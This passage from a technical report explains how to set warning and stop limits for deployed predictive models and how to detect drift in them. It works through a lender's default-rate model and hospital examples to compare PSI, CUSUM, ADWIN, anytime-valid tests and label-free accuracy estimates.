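IHI reports that some health organisations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the knowledge to interpret a warning, but shared responsibility can mean that nobody acts. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two designated overseers of a hiring system when they wrote down the roles using their template for human oversight. The three specialists can share the work if one named person is accountable for each indicator.

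Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, designs its AI monitoring around how staff should respond when a metric changes. Its plans specify the metrics, when staff review them, who must act on a change and what that person must do (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*). They cover whether the system runs properly, stays accurate and still benefits clinicians and patients. Such planning seems to be rare. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

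### A warning limit from noise, a stop limit from harm

The lender's limits of 4.6% and 5.7% come from different kinds of reasoning. Even if the true default rate stays at 4%, the observed rate will vary by chance from month to month. For 10,000 loans, the standard error, which measures this variation, is about 0.2 percentage points. The warning limit is three standard errors above 4%, which is 4.6% or 460 defaults. A rate above this limit is unlikely to be due to chance, so the lender should look for a cause, but the rise may be too small to matter.

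The stop limit depends on money. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 300 and a default loses it 5,000. If a share p of loans default, the average profit per loan is

300(1 − p) − 5,000p = 300 − 5,300p

This is zero when p = 300/5,300, or about 5.7%. At the original 4% the lender earns 88 per loan, and at 5% it earns 35. The rise to 5% therefore costs it 530,000 a month. That is well past the warning limit and a good reason to raise prices or tighten approvals, but lending is still profitable.

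The number of loans affects the warning limit but not the stop limit. A lender with a million loans a month would have a warning limit of 4.06%, at which it would earn only about 3 less per loan than at 4%, so it would get warnings about changes that hardly matter. With 1,000 loans a month, the warning limit would be 5.9%, which is above the stop limit. Lending could then be losing money before the lender had statistical grounds for a warning, so a small lender would have to combine several months of loans or accept more false alarms.

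*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends that firms define how many false alarms and missed problems they will tolerate, and recalibrate their limits on a regular schedule and after major changes. The stop limit should change only when the costs change, but recalibrating the warning limit this way is reasonable as long as someone first decides whether the new level is acceptable. If the lender simply adopted 5% as its new normal, its warning limit would rise to 5.65%, almost the same as the stop limit.

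Break-even is also a lenient stop limit. The calculation leaves out the harm that default does to borrowers. It also ignores the label delay. By the time the lender learns that one month's loans have a default rate of 5.7%, it has granted about 120,000 more. If it insisted on earning at least 50 per loan, the stop limit would be 4.7%, barely above the warning limit. The choice between 4.7% and 5.7% depends on how much loss the lender's board will accept and how much harm to borrowers a regulator will accept, so it can't be settled by a statistical method.

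For some harms, one case is enough to require action. In the *Policy Cards* example, the agent must never issue a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or triage a patient without vital-sign data, and a single violation triggers the plan for withdrawing the system.

### Borrowed limits

Many limits have no such reasoning behind them. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that described problems with thresholds and alerts, including badly set thresholds that trigger so many alerts that engineers start to ignore them. Firms that don't know where to set a limit can be tempted to use a published number.

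AESIA's annex gives plenty of example limits but doesn't explain how it derived them. Its example range is 0% to 10% for the error rate and 85% to 100% for accuracy. These ranges are inconsistent, since a system with 87% accuracy meets the second but has an error rate of 13%, which fails the first. They also suit the lender badly, because a useless model that predicted no defaults would be wrong about only 4% of loans and pass both tests.

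The example ranges start at 80% for recall (the share of actual defaulters that a model catches) and 0.7 for F1. The earlier one-input model was exactly right at validation about salaried and self-employed borrowers, but it fails both tests if the lender flags all the self-employed, because it catches only half the defaulters and its F1 score is 0.17. Even the blood sugar range in the insulin pump example, 70 to 99 mg/dL, is the usual one for a fasting person without diabetes, so a pump that raised an alarm above 99 would do so after most meals.

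The best-documented case of a copied limit is the four-fifths rule. US employment regulators use it as a rule of thumb, treating a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned the rule into a general fairness metric with a cut-off of 0.8, which then spread through popular software toolkits. In the process, the comparison group changed from the group with the highest rate to the majority group. The metric also leaves out the legal context, in which US courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance and an employer can defend a disparity by showing a business need.

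The result can also depend on which outcome the lender counts. If it approves 90% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which passes. But it refuses the second group at twice the rate of the first, 20% compared with 10%.

Shared limits let a regulator compare firms, spare small firms some work, and make it harder for a firm to pick a limit it already meets. Regulators with few resources adopted the four-fifths rule to help them decide which cases to pursue, and a lender can likewise use a borrowed limit as a reason to look more closely. To justify stopping a system or declaring it fair on the basis of that limit, the lender would need to show that the number fits its own loans and the harm it is trying to prevent.

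## How is a real change told apart from chance?

The lender's default rate varies by chance, so a sensitive warning rule produces *false alarms*, warnings raised when nothing relevant has changed. With the same amount of data, a less sensitive rule produces fewer false alarms but has a longer *detection delay*, the time between a harmful change and the warning that reveals it.

The standard error behind the lender's warning limit comes from the default rate p and the number of loans n:

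√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96/10,000) ≈ 0.2 percentage points

A rise from 4% to 5% is therefore about five standard errors, so one month's loans are enough to detect it once their outcomes are known. Telling a real change from chance is harder when the change is smaller, the group is smaller or checks are frequent.

### The population stability index

Banks most often check for a changed population with the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst sorts applicants into bands by score and compares each band's current share, p, with its share in the development data, q:

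PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

Suppose each of the lender's five bands held 20% of applicants during development, and the shares are now 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

| Band | Share before | Share now | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
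| 5 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.135 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that banks use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

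A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a PSI this high, which depends on the number of applicants, n. If the population hasn't changed, n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. For five bands, chance produces a PSI above 9.49/n only 5% of the time. That threshold is 0.19 for 50 applicants and 0.00095 for 10,000, so the lender's 0.135 could easily be chance with 50 applicants but not with 10,000. Shares of 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% give a PSI of 0.005, which is too low to count as a change under the customary rule but far higher than chance would produce among 10,000 applicants.

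The usual PSI cut-offs cause many false alarms in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten bands with no change, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of cases. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, applied a cut-off of 0.2 to 30 daily batches drawn from unchanged census data. Batches of 50 people triggered alarms on all 30 days, while batches of 200 triggered them on 1.6 days on average. This is partly because, with ten bands and 50 people, the PSI averages about 9/50, or 0.18, by chance alone.

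Potgieter and colleagues also object that the 0.25 cut-off misses moderate changes in large samples. That criticism is weaker because their simulated change had a true PSI of 0.1, so a precise estimate should fall well below 0.25.

Replacing the cut-offs with significance tests creates the opposite problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male clients moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but few bankers would consider the change important. The paper suggests measuring the size of the change in a way that doesn't depend on the sample.

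Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether any band's share has moved by more than a stated tolerance. This lets a bank connect the test to its losses. Suppose the default risks in the lender's five bands are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, which average 4%. If no band's share moves by more than five points, the average predicted default rate can't change by more than 0.05 × (1% + 2% + 3% + 5% + 9%), or one percentage point. The PSI doesn't show the direction of a change. It would be 0.135 both for the shift in the table, which raises the average prediction to 4.95%, and for the same shift towards the safe bands, which would lower it to 3.05%.

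### Two-sample tests

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* works on the scores themselves and needs no bands. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

In the lender's example, the share of applicants in the first two bands falls from 40% to 25%, so D is at least 0.15. To be significant at the 5% level, D must exceed about 0.019 with 10,000 applicants in each sample, or 0.19 with 100 in each.

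This test handles one ordered variable at a time. For categories such as region, analysts can use a chi-square test. To compare many variables together, they can use *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares how similar cases are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. They can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, the data have changed.

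### Control charts and CUSUM

A two-sample test compares two blocks of data once, while a *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, tracks a measurement over time and signals when the measurement crosses a limit. The lender's warning limit of 4.6%, three standard errors above 4%, is one such limit.

Statisticians describe such a chart by its *average run length*, the average number of checks before an alarm. If nothing changes, chance pushes the monthly rate more than three standard errors above its usual level in about 0.135% of months, so the lender can expect a false alarm about once in 740 months. A rise to 5% will usually trigger an alarm in the first month. However, a rise to 4.2%, about one standard error, takes 44 months on average to trigger one, because the chart uses only the current month's data.

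*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps that evidence. Let z be the number of standard errors by which a month's default rate exceeds 4%. Each month the lender updates a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the default rate is 4.2% every month, S grows by about half a point a month and passes 5 in the tenth month.

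| Average months to an alarm | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 740 | 930 |
| Rise to 4.2% | 44 | 10 |
| Rise to 5% | 1 | Between 1 and 2 |

These figures are based on the assumption that monthly rates are independent and normally distributed, and they exclude the 12-month wait for outcomes. CUSUM detects the small rise four times as fast as the chart and with fewer false alarms, but the chart detects the large rise slightly faster. A lender can run both, but this produces somewhat more false alarms.

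### Small groups and many indicators

For a subgroup of 500 loans a month, the standard error is about 0.88 points, so one month's loans can't reliably reveal a rise from 4% to 5%. For the rise to equal three standard errors, the lender needs

n = 3² × 0.04 × 0.96/0.01² ≈ 3,460 loans

or about seven months of lending. Even then the chance of an alarm is only about half, because the observed rate is as likely to fall just below the limit as just above it. A 90% chance takes about 7,500 loans, or 15 months. The CUSUM above would detect the rise after about eight months on average.

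Checking more indicators shortens the time to a false alarm. If the lender tests 20 independent indicators every week at the 5% level, it will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week on average. The chance of at least one in any given week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each indicator is tested at 0.25%. The lender then gets 2.6 false alarms a year instead of 52. But a one-sided alarm now needs a deviation of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.6, so detecting the same change takes almost three times as much data. The lender can avoid needing this extra data by dropping indicators that would never lead to action.

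### Adaptive windows

Control charts and CUSUM need a known baseline. *ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, estimates one from recent data. It stores a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and discards the older data. A common form of the threshold is

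ε = √((2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′)

where m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁), σ² is the variance in the window, and δ′ is the chosen error level δ divided by the window's length. The division corrects for the number of possible splits.

After a year at 4%, with δ set to 5%, ADWIN would need about 16,000 loans at 5% before the one-point difference exceeded the threshold. That is a little over a month and a half of lending, compared with one month for the control chart. ADWIN takes longer because it doesn't assume a baseline. Discarding old data is also a risk for the lender, because 5% becomes the new normal after the alarm and someone still has to compare it with the 4% that the bank approved.

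### Checking at every moment

An ordinary significance test controls false alarms only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance. Testing after each new batch and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely. If a 5% test is run five times at even intervals on accumulating data, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, and with ten tests it is about 19%. If the testing never stops, a false alarm is practically certain.

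*Anytime-valid* methods solve this problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm over all checks together. One way to build such a method is to treat the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 and bets that the lender's default rate has risen to 5%. Each default multiplies the gambler's money by 0.05/0.04, or 1.25, and each repayment multiplies it by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. If the true rate is still 4%, these bets are fair:

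0.04 × (0.05/0.04) + 0.96 × (0.95/0.96) = 1

A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum, however long the game lasts. The lender can therefore check after every loan outcome and raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting sum, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the true rate is 5%, the money typically reaches that level after about 2,500 outcomes, which is a quarter of one month's loans, or five months of loans in the subgroup of 500. If the true rate is 4.4%, the same bets tend to lose money, so practical methods spread the money over several bets.

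Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply this idea to any measure of error with fixed upper and lower bounds. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the error measure and the largest acceptable increase, ε.
2. From a labelled sample taken before release, calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error.
3. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound L on its average error since release, using a method whose bounds hold at all times together.
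4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the whole series of lower bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the incoming data keep changing, as long as cases are independent and the analyst uses a bound designed for changing data.

A long good record can delay the alarm. If a model's error rate is 4% for two years and then rises to 5%, the average since release takes another two years to reach 4.5%. One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If a new test starts each month at the 5% level, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, but the lender can no longer say that there will probably never be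 one.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to shorten the wait for an alarm in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They add machine-generated labels to a small set of true ones and use the true labels to correct the resulting bias. When the generated labels are good, this gives tighter bounds and earlier alarms with the same kind of guarantee.

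### Auditing as a test of constraints

The same reasoning applies to the audits that Vadlamani and colleagues propose, which estimate the risk that a system breaks a stated constraint. For the lender, one constraint might be that the default rate stays below the stop limit of 5.7%.

Suppose an auditor observes a default rate of 5%. For 10,000 loans, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6% to 5.4%. If that whole range is below the permitted maximum, the evidence supports compliance. For 500 loans, the interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. If the maximum falls inside that range, the auditor has good evidence of neither violation nor compliance and should report the result as undecided. A dashboard that shows green whenever a test finds no violation hides this difference, and it will show green most often for the groups with the least data. An auditor who checks repeatedly needs an anytime-valid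 interval, which is wider.

Someone still has to specify the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues report that one auditing tool supported both sides' claims in the COMPAS dispute, each under its own definition of fairness.

### How well do detectors perform?

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting change by simulating many kinds of it in two collections of images. The best method ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of the existing image classifier, with a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small changes, though it found all the large ones.

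Benchmarks from 2026 mostly test detectors that follow a stream of cases. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that they generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. They also show how much the results depend on the model a detector monitors, by pairing three detectors with three prediction models on one artificial stream with gradual changes. The third detector, DDM, is a control chart for a model's error rate. The table gives the lowest and highest result for each detector.

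| Detector | Cases between false alarms | Cases until detection | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 4,365 to 9,728 | 405 to 603 | 20% to 40% |
| CUSUM | 28,891 to 91,195 | 841 to 2,858 | 30% to 60% |
| DDM | 1,408 to 238,456 | 358 to 2,689 | 40% to 80% |

At 10,000 loans a month, the drift detector ADWIN would raise one or two false alarms a month. Another detector, DDM, would raise one every two years with one prediction model and seven a month with another. The detection delays include only the changes that a detector found, so a detector with a short delay can still miss many changes.

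In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they had inserted artificial changes. Three less familiar detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, did best across the different kinds of change. Settings tuned on other datasets clearly beat the defaults, which Iovine and colleagues had used throughout. But Cerqueira and colleagues first shuffled each dataset to remove any changes already in it, which also removed seasonal patterns. A lender whose applicants differ every December could get many more false alarms than the detectors produced in the benchmark.

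Evidence from real use is scarce. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, of which 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. I would therefore choose a detector by replaying the lender's own records through each candidate, first from a stable period to count false alarms, and then with a rise to 5% added to measure how long the detector takes to notice it.

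### Significant but harmless, harmful but missed

A change can be real without making a model less accurate, so even a perfect test for change would not detect harm. In one of the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, a classifier was trained to recognise objects photographed from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The method correctly detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate. At the lender, customers have become riskier, and the shift in the score bands gives a PSI of 0.135. If the risk within each band is unchanged, however, every prediction is still right.

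The PSI can also miss a real change, which is worse. Suppose each band keeps its 20% share while the default risk in every band rises by a quarter. The default rate is now 5%, the model still predicts 4%, and the PSI is zero. More data would not help, because the index compares only score distributions, and those have not changed.

In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested detectors on simulated data streams in which either the inputs or their relation to outcomes changed. A detector that looked only at inputs missed every change in the relation. Detectors that followed the model's errors, including ADWIN and DDM, raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, because a model can make more errors when new cases are harder to predict. Oda proposes a method that measures the two kinds of change separately, and it made no mistakes in 40 runs. Oda also designed the streams, so the method needs an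 independent test.

The distinction affects whether a firm should retrain its model. In Oda's experiment, retraining after a real change in the relation between inputs and outcomes raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. Retraining after a harmless change in the inputs used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. False alarms can also make a system less accurate if it retrains after each one. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) reports that many false alarms reduced accuracy in nearly all the combinations tested.

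Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid part of this problem by testing for an increase in error and ignoring changes that don't cause one. They distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set their method to warn only if the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered a warning, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. But the method needs true labels, and the lender has to wait 12 months for those.

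## What can be known before the true outcomes arrive?

The 12-month wait for outcomes makes it hard to know how accurate the lender's model is now. Some outcomes also never arrive, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Accuracy is hard to measure in hospitals too, because staff act on a warning and may prevent the illness it predicted.

### Late outcomes and early signs

The wait for true outcomes depends on the business. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports waits of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, while a report of suspected money laundering may take years to resolve.

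Firms can shorten the wait with a *proxy*, an earlier measurement that stands in for the outcome. The payment company Stripe, for example, uses disputes over card payments as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse. The lender could use missed payments. Suppose borrowers have normally missed two payments on 1.5% of its loans by the end of the loans' third month. If every borrower's risk rises by a quarter, that share should rise to about 1.9%. For 10,000 loans, the difference is about three standard errors, so the lender has roughly an even chance of a warning from the first affected month's loans. The warning would come nine months before the lender knows those loans' default rate.

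Early arrears are a reliable proxy for default only if the relation between the two stays the same. If borrowers keep up at first but default when an introductory interest rate ends, the three-month arrears figure will look normal. If the lender starts to offer payment holidays, missed payments will fall even though borrowers are no less likely to default. The lender can check the proxy on old loans by comparing early arrears with the eventual default rate for each month's loans, and should repeat the check as new outcomes arrive. Naveed and colleagues list proxy validation as one of six areas where monitoring needs work.

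### Applicants without a repayment record

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a problem that waiting can't solve. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge grants bail, so past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Those decisions also distort the evaluation of any replacement because, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that the replacement is meant to improve.

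To measure how testing only on approved borrowers distorts a credit model's results, the microloan company Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random in Spain, including ones it would normally have refused. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way. Models tested only on the usual borrowers looked better than they were, with a typical error of 0.12 in their estimated AUROC, about a quarter of the distance between guessing (0.5) and perfect ranking (1). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reviews research finding that fairness measures are also unreliable when calculated on approved applicants alone.

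Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 0.01 by including the refused applicants. They used existing credit scores to estimate each one's probability of default, drew outcomes at random from those probabilities, calculated AUROC, and averaged the result over many draws. Simply giving more weight to approved applicants who resembled refused ones did not help. Because the drawn outcomes are still guesses based on the old scores, this method won't detect refused applicants becoming riskier in a way those scores don't capture.

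Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose the lender assigns applications to its loan officers at random, and one officer approves 90 out of 100 while another approves 70. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 90 loans and removes the 20 that the model ranks as riskiest. If the remaining 70 have fewer defaults than the strict officer's 70, the model's selection was better than the strict officer's. The comparison is impossible at a firm that makes every decision with one model and one cut-off.

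An analyst can calculate a range for the missing outcomes instead of guessing them. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) does this by assuming a limit on how much the odds of default differ between approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, and 4% of the approved applicants default, then between 2.0% and 7.7% of the refused ones would have defaulted. More loans of the same kind would not narrow this range. The factor of two is a judgement that the lender has to defend, because its own records can't confirm it.

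Most outcomes can be missing. Of the 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012 that Mansouri examined, only 53,367 had known outcomes. Recovering a few well-chosen outcomes can help. In an experiment that hid known loan repayments, Mansouri recovered about 16% of them, starting with those that would narrow the range most. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the repayments were chosen at random. A real lender might learn from a credit bureau whether a refused applicant repaid a loan elsewhere, though that loan may have had different terms.

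### Approving some loans at random

A randomised holdout like Monedo's gives the most direct evidence, because chance decides who gets a loan. Suppose that each month the lender approves 100 applicants it would otherwise refuse, and 15% of them default. If it earns 300 on a repaid loan and loses 5,000 on a default, it loses an average of 495 per loan, or 594,000 a year. That is slightly more than the 530,000 it loses in a single month when its overall default rate is 5% instead of 4%. After a year of this lending and the 12-month wait for outcomes, it would know the default rate of refused applicants to within about two percentage points.

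The more serious objection is the harm to borrowers. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell seriously behind, compared with about 770 at the usual rate of 39%. A lender can limit the harm by making the loans small, or by choosing only applicants just below the cut-off. If 7% of those applicants default, the lender loses an average of only 71 per loan, but the experiment provides no information about the riskiest applicants. The lender could protect borrowers who default by writing off their debts, but if borrowers knew this, some would have less reason to repay, and the experiment would no longer measure ordinary default.

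In medicine, the limits on randomising are tighter. A hospital can't leave patients with probable sepsis untreated to find out whether its alerts were right. It can randomise when clinicians don't know which of two options is better, such as discharging a patient with or without a follow-up appointment. It can also assign the recommended option more often, so that fewer patients receive care that the system advised against.

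### When a correct warning looks false

If a warning leads to treatment that works, the predicted illness doesn't occur and the warning counts as a false alarm. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), from the University of California, San Francisco, and the US Food and Drug Administration, study this problem in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment.

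Suppose the model flags 200 patients. Half of them would be readmitted without follow-up, and a follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk. Clinicians arrange appointments for most of the 200, particularly the sicker ones.

| Flagged patients | Number | Risk without follow-up | Left without follow-up | Readmitted among those | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 100 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
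| Less sick | 100 | 40% | 30 | 12 | 3.33 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 50% | 40 | 18 | | 100 |

Of the 160 patients with appointments, 41 return to hospital, which brings total readmissions to 59. The model's precision therefore appears to be 30%, although 50% of the flagged patients would have returned without help. The model might later deteriorate until only 30% of flagged patients are truly at risk, and clinicians might lose trust in it and stop arranging appointments. The observed precision would still be 30%, so the indicator would not show the deterioration.

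The bias can also make a model look too good. If clinicians leave mostly safe patients without follow-up, few of those patients return, and the model's low-risk predictions seem more reliable than they are.

The last two columns of the table show a causal adjustment called *inverse propensity weighting*. The analyst looks only at patients without follow-up and weights each by one divided by the probability of not receiving it. Only one in ten of the sicker patients had no follow-up, so each of those patients counts as ten. The unweighted readmission rate in this group is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The weighted rate is 100 out of 200, which recovers the true 50%.

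The adjustment needs two assumptions. First, every kind of patient must have some chance of going without follow-up. Feng and colleagues point out that this assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate. If clinicians treated all the sicker patients, the table would have no untreated sicker patient to count as ten. Second, the records must contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's risk. A doctor who arranges an appointment because a patient looks frail, without writing that down, breaks this assumption, and the hospital can't detect this from its data. The hospital also has to spend time learning how clinicians respond to the model before monitoring can start. Randomising the appointments removes the need for the second assumption, because the hospital then sets the probabilities itself.

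Feng and colleagues compared several monitoring methods in 12 simulated situations, each with a sudden change in patients' risk. Monitoring the uncorrected figures was the fastest method when risk changed for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. The best method checked whether predictions were too extreme for any subgroup, given the treatment that each patient received. It needs no weights, but without randomisation it still relies on complete records. Randomised data led to faster detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up, because clinicians gave fewer patients an appointment when follow-up was not randomised. These results come from simulations of one kind of model, so a hospital would need to run its own simulations before choosing a method.

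### Labels from experts

For some systems, an expert can supply the label straight away. A hospital that uses AI to read 10,000 scans a month could ask radiologists to reread 400 of them without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI was wrong on 5% of the sample, its true error rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The hospital needs to choose the scans at random, because rereading only those on which staff and the AI disagreed would miss the errors that both made.

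Experts can also estimate what would have happened to patients whose treatment prevented the true outcome from being observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) applies this to predictions of neurological recovery. The study compares a model's predictions with actual outcomes where these are known, and separately with experts' opinions for the remaining patients. It treats those opinions as informed guesses, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a known outcome.

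A small sample of expert labels becomes more useful when combined with machine-generated labels, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues. In one of their tests, a model classified images that gradually became noisier, and the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. These results allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarms further.

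The lender can't use expert labels in this way. An underwriter can judge whether a loan officer followed the rules, but can only predict whether this month's borrowers will default, which the model already does.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy without current labels. The simplest is *average confidence*. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it gives. If its probabilities are well calibrated, it should be right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, so its average confidence equals its expected accuracy.

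The lender's one-input model gives salaried applicants a 2.5% risk of default and self-employed applicants 10%. The more likely outcome for both groups is repayment, with a confidence of 97.5% and 90%. At validation, 80% of applicants were salaried, so the estimated accuracy is

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 90% = 96%

This is the same as an estimated default rate of 4%. If the self-employed share rises to a third and each group's risk stays the same, the estimate correctly rises to 5%, and the lender learns of the increase a year before the labels arrive.

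Average confidence is too high if the model is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to correct for this with *average thresholded confidence* (ATC):

1. Run the model on labelled validation cases that were not part of its training data, and record its confidence and its errors.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
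3. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases.
4. Take the share of new cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 labelled scans, and exactly 100 scans have a confidence below 70%. The threshold is then 70%. If 160 of the next 1,000 scans fall below it, the estimated accuracy drops from 90% to 84%. The low-confidence scans don't have to be the ones the model misread, as long as their number matches the number of errors. An overconfident model gets a higher threshold. The method assumes that the same threshold still gives the right count after the data change.

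Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text. On new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On satellite images, the errors were 2.7 and 12.8 points. Both methods did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the objects in the training data, with ATC off by 7 to 18 points and average confidence by 22 to 30. A firm especially needs a reliable estimate when it extends a system to a new group of customers, but it could face errors of this size.

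Confidence-based estimates also tend to err in the dangerous direction. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) notes that they usually overestimate accuracy when data change naturally, because confidence is less reliable for cases unlike the training data. The paper proposes counting very unusual cases as errors and using confidence only for the rest.

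More recent methods keep the basic approach and add information. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models before applying a threshold like ATC's. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) again finds that average confidence overestimates performance, and proposes a method whose errors mostly stay below 0.1. But that method compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. A lender using it would take the old 4% default rate as its reference, even though the lender needs to know whether that rate still holds.

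### Same applications, different default rates

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), label-free methods commonly assume that P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes, stays the same. The lender's example shows what happens when that relation changes.

| | Self-employed applicants | Estimated default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 20% | 4% | 4% |
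| More self-employed applicants, same risks | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| Same mix of applicants, every risk a quarter higher | 20% | 4% | 5% |

The last row shows the kind of change that left the PSI at zero. Average confidence doesn't reveal it, because it stays at 96%. ATC doesn't detect it either, because the share of applicants below any threshold is unchanged.

Measures calculated without the true outcomes cannot detect a change in the risks alone, meaning a change in how likely an outcome is for given inputs. These measures use only the inputs and the model's outputs, and a locked model's outputs depend only on the inputs. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any such measure. A detector that raises a false alarm in 5% of months when nothing has changed will therefore also raise an alarm in 5% of months when only the risks change, which is no better than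 raising alarms at random.

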